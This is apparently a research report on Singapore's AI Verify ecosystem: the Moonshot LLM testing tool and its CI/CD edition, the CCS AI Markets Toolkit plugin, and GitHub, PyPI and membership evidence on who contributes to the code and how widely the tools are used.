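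IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* links to Moonshot's repository. According to the Foundation's FAQ, Moonshot now implements the kit's core benchmarks, which cover five risks: hallucination and inaccuracy, bias in decision making, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

The main repository was at version 0.7.6 on 3 February 2026. The Foundation still describes Moonshot as a beta in that version's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

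### The edition for automated pipelines

Many software teams use a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, which automatically tests and releases software whenever a developer changes it. The 2024 primer already said that Moonshot would work with such pipelines. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also describes test runs that need no supervision.

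The developers later made a separate edition, `moonshot-cicd`, for this purpose. In its README, which a mirror site reproduces, IMDA calls it the "general availability" version, meaning it is ready for ordinary use. A team installs it as a Docker image (a package with a program and everything it needs to run) and starts the tests with a single command. The first batch of tests is for question-and-answer applications.

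This edition is probably what the developers call Moonshot v1. A mirrored copy of AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot Integration Automation Test* has separate test suites for v0, which includes a web interface, and for v1. The v1 suite checks the connection to Amazon S3 storage, a feature also listed in the `moonshot-cicd` README. Moonshot seems to have two parallel lines, a beta with version numbers starting with 0 and a v1 for pipelines.

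### How Moonshot and AI Verify are connected

Moonshot and AI Verify share a governance framework and a way to generate a summary report. IMDA says in the `moonshot-cicd` README that Moonshot's JSON result files are compatible with the AI Verify Testing Framework and that companies can use them to generate the report.

The program that reads these files is almost certainly Process Checks, a web application for generative AI. According to the AI Verify Foundation's page about the Framework, a company uses it to record its practices under the 11 principles and can then generate a summary report. The README presents Process Checks as a companion to Moonshot, and the developers test it as part of Moonshot v1. It is also the only reporting tool the README mentions, though neither the README nor the Framework page explicitly says that it opens Moonshot's files.

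The link probably dates from mid-2025. The Foundation released the generative AI version of the Framework on 29 May 2025. The README describes the Starter Kit as recently released and uses the title of the draft then open for consultation.

The AI Verify Toolkit is not part of this arrangement. Version 2.0 accepts only tables and images, and the Foundation directs users with language-model applications to Moonshot in its FAQ. The code is also separate. Moonshot has its own repository and Python package, and DepScope doesn't list it among the package requirements for test engine 2.2.1. Process Checks is a third program with its own Docker image.

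This is easy to miss because the toolkit and Process Checks both produce a "summary report" on the same 11 principles. A bank testing a loan model and a customer service chatbot would need the toolkit for the loan model and Moonshot with Process Checks for the chatbot. It would get two reports, and its compliance staff would have to fill in two different checklists.

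## Who has written the code and plugins, and how active is the community?

IMDA's developers appear to have written nearly all of Moonshot's code, at least in its first year. There is less evidence about who wrote the AI Verify Toolkit. The clearest example of a plugin from outside IMDA is the AI Markets Toolkit (AIM Toolkit), which comes from another part of the Singapore government.

### The AIM Toolkit

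The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCS or CCCS) enforces the country's competition and consumer protection laws. It launched the AIM Toolkit on 24 September 2025 at a regional conference on competition policy, according to CCCS's *ASEAN Charts New Era for Region’s Economic Resilience* (2025). IMDA helped develop the toolkit.

The AIM Toolkit has a narrower purpose than AI Verify. It helps a company find out whether its AI model, or the way it does business with the model, might break the Competition Act or the Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Markets Toolkit Launched to Help Businesses Evaluate AI Technology*, an update from a network of law firms, counts 49 process checks. A company answers them in the same way as AI Verify's own checks. CCS's *Fact Sheet* groups the checks under eight principles:

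| Principle | Area | Example of what the company should ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-competitive algorithms | Competition | The algorithm doesn't help competitors to fix prices |
| Accessibility | Competition | Other businesses can get key inputs for AI on reasonable terms |
| Flexibility | Competition | Users can move their information to a rival service |
| Fairness | Competition and consumer protection | Rankings don't favour a brand without an objective reason |
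| Transparency | Consumer protection | Claims about what the AI can do are accurate |
| Diversity | Good practice | The company engages with open-source development |
| Accountability | Good practice | People harmed by the AI's output can seek redress |
| Accuracy | Good practice | The company retests and retrains the model as its performance declines |

The AIM Toolkit also has two technical tests: SHAP for explainability, and a comparison of a model's errors between groups for fairness. AI Verify already offered both kinds of test, and CCS built the AIM Toolkit on the AI Verify Toolkit, so the calculations are almost certainly those of the stock plugins. The AIM Toolkit has no robustness test.

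CCS added a way to interpret the results. If SHAP shows that a competitor's actions heavily influence a model's decisions, the company may be colluding through its algorithm. If a customer's age heavily influences prices, the company may be taking advantage of vulnerable people. Neither result proves an offence. For example, a shop that cuts its prices whenever a rival does is competing normally, but its model would also show a high SHAP value for the rival's price.

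For the fairness test, CCS gives the example of an online marketplace whose model rates other sellers' products as less relevant to a search than the marketplace's own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers would find 1,000 products from other sellers relevant, along with 200 of the marketplace's own. The model wrongly marks 150 of the 1,000 as irrelevant, and 6 of the 200. If "irrelevant" is the positive prediction, then:

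false positive rate = relevant products marked irrelevant / all relevant products

other sellers: 150 / 1,000 = 15%

the marketplace's own: 6 / 200 = 3%

Other sellers' products are five times as likely to drop down the results by mistake. A bank would use the same formula to compare two groups of loan applicants, so CCS didn't need new statistics to apply it to businesses.

The tests cover only supervised classification and regression models. A company with a generative AI product can skip them and still complete the checklist. The toolkit then generates a report with recommendations.

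Companies can add the AIM Toolkit to AI Verify as a plugin or use it as a standalone tool, according to CCS's *AIM Toolkit FAQ*. CCS's *AI Markets Toolkit* (2025), the project's landing page, links to a quick start guide for installation. The software runs on the company's own machines, and CCS can't see the model, the data or the results.

Using the toolkit is voluntary, and CCS doesn't endorse companies that complete the assessment. However, if a company breaks the law in a way that it had used the toolkit to guard against, CCS may treat that use as a mitigating factor when it sets the penalty. CCS recommends running the assessment at least three times, for example before releasing a model and after a major change in business policy. It also advises companies to keep the original reports, the date and time of each run, their reasons for skipping any checks and a record of what they did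 afterwards.

The AIM Toolkit is good evidence that another organisation can adapt AI Verify for its own purpose. It is weaker evidence of a wider community, because CCS is a statutory board of the Ministry of Trade and Industry and had IMDA's help. Veritas, the other large addition, also came from a project led by a state body, the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

It is unclear whether any company, university or individual has published a plugin. PyPI lists 13 packages under the AI Verify Foundation's account, but an outside developer would normally publish under a different account. A company could also build a plugin and install it from a zip file without ever publishing it.

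### Who wrote Moonshot?

More is known about Moonshot, because GitHub records who proposes each change to its code. Developers propose changes by opening pull requests, and someone with the right permissions decides whether to merge them. Anyone can also open an issue to report a bug, ask a question or make a suggestion.

Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / aiverify-foundation / moonshot issue stats* gives the totals for Moonshot's main repository in late November 2024, when the repository was just under a year old. Seventeen accounts had opened 250 pull requests, and the project had merged 207 of them. Ten accounts with "imda" in their names opened 234 of the 250 (94%), an automated account opened 8, and everyone else opened the remaining 8.

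Account names are imperfect evidence of who employs a developer. GitHub doesn't check that someone with "imda" in their username works at IMDA, and the owner might be a contractor or have left. An IMDA employee could also use a personal account that doesn't mention the agency. One of the eight accounts that Ecosyste.ms lists as maintainers has no "imda" in its name.

GitHub also attaches a label to each pull request. "Collaborator" means that the project has given the account special access to the repository. "Contributor" means that the account has had code accepted before, and "None" means that it has no recorded connection to the project. It would be easy to take the second and third labels as signs of an outsider, but the totals suggest otherwise. The eight maintainers opened 205 pull requests, exactly the number with the "Collaborator" label, so the pull requests almost certainly divide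 like this:

| Who opened the pull request | "Collaborator" | "Contributor" or "None" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts with "imda" in their names | 203 | 31 | 234 |
| Automated account | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Other accounts | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 205 | 45 | 250 |

Outsiders probably opened about 6 pull requests. Counting everyone without the "Collaborator" label as an outsider would give 45. The true number could be slightly lower than 6, because Ecosyste.ms names only the 15 most active authors, and the other two, who opened one pull request each, might also work for IMDA.

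Few people outside IMDA changed the code, but outsiders were more active in reporting problems. Twenty-one accounts had opened 30 issues. Accounts with "imda" in their names opened at least 7 of these, so other people opened at most 23, or about three quarters. Some outsiders were clearly trying the software.

A pull request may correct one spelling mistake or add thousands of lines, so 94% of the pull requests isn't necessarily 94% of the code. The count also stops in November 2024, before the versions with the Starter Kit workflow, and covers only the main repository. Moonshot keeps its test datasets in a separate one, `moonshot-data`, where an outside researcher with a new benchmark would be more likely to contribute.

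### Who wrote the AI Verify Toolkit?

Academics who assessed the AI Verify toolkit at version 0.10, probably in late 2023 or early 2024, counted 14 active contributors to its repository, excluding two automated accounts. They described the rate of changes as low. This is the closest equivalent to Moonshot's figures, which can't be applied to AI Verify because it has a different repository, an older codebase and different users.

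That count doesn't separate IMDA's staff from outsiders. IMDA built the toolkit before opening the code, so its own developers could easily account for most of the 14, but any percentage would be a guess. The count is also too old to cover the work on version 2.0.

In the repository's 2024 README, the AI Verify Foundation encourages outsiders to contribute, points them to guidelines and developer tools, and provides an issue tracker and a discussion board.

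The academics thought several things were holding back wider use. The toolkit supported too few kinds of model, and one early user had struggled to test a human resources chatbot with it. The documentation was meant for programmers, governance specialists and risk managers all at once, and didn't have enough detail for any of them. The three published accounts of companies using the toolkit (IBM, Singapore Airlines and X0PA) gave little detail about how the companies had set it up or what they changed as a result.

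They recommended appointing someone specifically to build a community, and working with professional bodies to find contributors. They also saw strengths in the toolkit, including reports that managers could understand and the option of testing a model without sending it to an outside auditor.

Some of this criticism is out of date, because version 2.0 supports more kinds of image model and Moonshot can test chatbots. The criticism about contributors is harder to dismiss, because better software doesn't by itself give a company a reason to share its improvements.

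### Stars, forks and downloads

GitHub users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, but they may never have installed it. A fork is a copy of the repository under another account. Developers often make one before proposing a change, though they may also want to build their own version or keep a copy.

The Ecosyste.ms entry for *mock-aiverify-apigw*, a small Python package for the AI Verify portal, listed 143 stars and 38 forks in spring 2025. The entry doesn't name the repository these figures describe, but it is probably the AI Verify repository, since the package is for that portal.

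Moonshot's figures are clearer. The *aiverify-foundation/moonshot* listing on Good First Issue, a site for people looking for projects to contribute to, shows 293 stars and 57 forks in mid-December 2025. By 3 February 2026, there were 308 stars and 59 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms. Moonshot was therefore still attracting some attention, gaining about two stars a week. It also had only two open issues, which could mean that the developers deal with problems quickly or that few people report any.

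Download counts are closer to a measure of use, but they are small and hard to interpret:

| Package | Downloads | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify test engine | 128 a week | Late April 2026 |
| Moonshot | 19 a week | 2026, at version 0.7.6 |
| `mock-aiverify-apigw` | 34 a month | Spring 2025 |

The first figure comes from DepScope and the second from DepScope's *aiverify-moonshot*. A separate, undated DepScope reading for the same version of the test engine is 112 a week, so the number varies.

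Download counts can exceed the number of users. PyPI Stats' *pip-verv*, a page of statistics for an unrelated package, has a general warning that counts may include downloads by automated pipelines and by mirror sites, which copy packages in bulk. A company that reinstalls the test engine every time it runs its automated tests could produce dozens of downloads a week. The stock tests also depend on the engine, so a data scientist who installs one of them usually downloads the engine too.

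The package in the last row gives a rough idea of how much of this traffic is automatic. Its name suggests that the developers uploaded it as a trial, and they hadn't updated it since its first release seven months earlier. Hardly anyone would have had a reason to install it, yet it had 34 downloads in a month, or about 8 a week. Moonshot had 19 a week, which isn't far above that.

However, the counts miss some users. The AI Verify Foundation recommends Docker for installing version 2.0, and PyPI doesn't count copies of the engine that come inside a ready-made Docker image. A bank could run the whole toolkit for a year without adding to the figure of 128. This undercounting is less of an issue for Moonshot, because its developers recommend `pip` to most users of the main edition, though the edition for automated pipelines uses Docker.

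### What members have contributed

The Foundation started with seven premier members and about 60 general members, and has grown since. *AI Verify Testing Ecosystem*, an undated page from the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions, gives nine premier members and more than 180 general members. These figures are second-hand, so the current total could well be different.

Companies can join the AI Verify Foundation without contributing code. In the Foundation's *What our general members say*, companies mostly explain why they support responsible AI. Access Partnership, for example, values working with expert groups on subjects such as AI ethics and data privacy.

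A few organisations have made more specific promises. In October 2024 the software company H2O.ai agreed to contribute benchmarks and code to Moonshot, and to support AI Verify's recommended tests on H2O.ai's commercial platform. The November 2024 count came too soon afterwards to show whether H2O.ai had contributed to Moonshot, and any benchmarks might have gone into the separate data repository. Support for the tests on H2O.ai's platform wouldn't show up in the Foundation's repositories.

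Resaro, a company that tests AI systems, has announced a partnership with the Foundation to advance its open-source toolkits, but the announcement doesn't identify any code that Resaro has written for them. AI Singapore, a national research programme, appears to keep modified copies of Moonshot. If so, it has found the code useful enough to adapt, but other users benefit from its changes only if it shares them.

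### How much does low public activity mean?

Outside developers may have barely taken part. Moonshot's pull requests are strong evidence for this, at least up to November 2024. The project was new, free and easy to find, and the Foundation had dozens of technology companies as members, yet accounts with no obvious link to IMDA opened only about 6 of 250 pull requests. The evidence for AI Verify is weaker but supports the same interpretation, since it has a small group of contributors, few code changes and no well-known plugin from a private company.

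The other interpretation is that companies are using and extending the toolkit in ways that don't show up on GitHub. The AI Verify Foundation invites testing firms and other companies to build on it, and the licence lets them do so without publishing their changes or telling anyone. A company that is testing a model for bias may also have good reasons to keep that private, especially if the results are bad.

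The AIM Toolkit gives this second view some support. It is a substantial adaptation of AI Verify that star and download counts would not have revealed. CCS announced it because, as a regulator, it wants companies to know about its tools, but a bank that built something similar for its own compliance department would have no reason to announce it.

The absence of public traces is consistent with both private use and no use at all. Private use could explain why the public numbers are low even if the toolkit is popular, but that possibility is not evidence of popularity. The toolkit's maintainers may know more, from members and from the firms that test AI systems, than anyone can work out from GitHub.

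The two views also concern different activities, writing the code and using it. Moonshot's pull requests are direct evidence of who writes its code, however many people use it privately. Its stars and downloads are poor evidence of whether it is widely used or not, and case studies or a survey of companies would be much more informative.

Competition cases could eventually provide some evidence too, because a company that wants CCS to reduce a penalty would have a strong reason to hand over its AIM Toolkit reports, with the dates it ran the tests.
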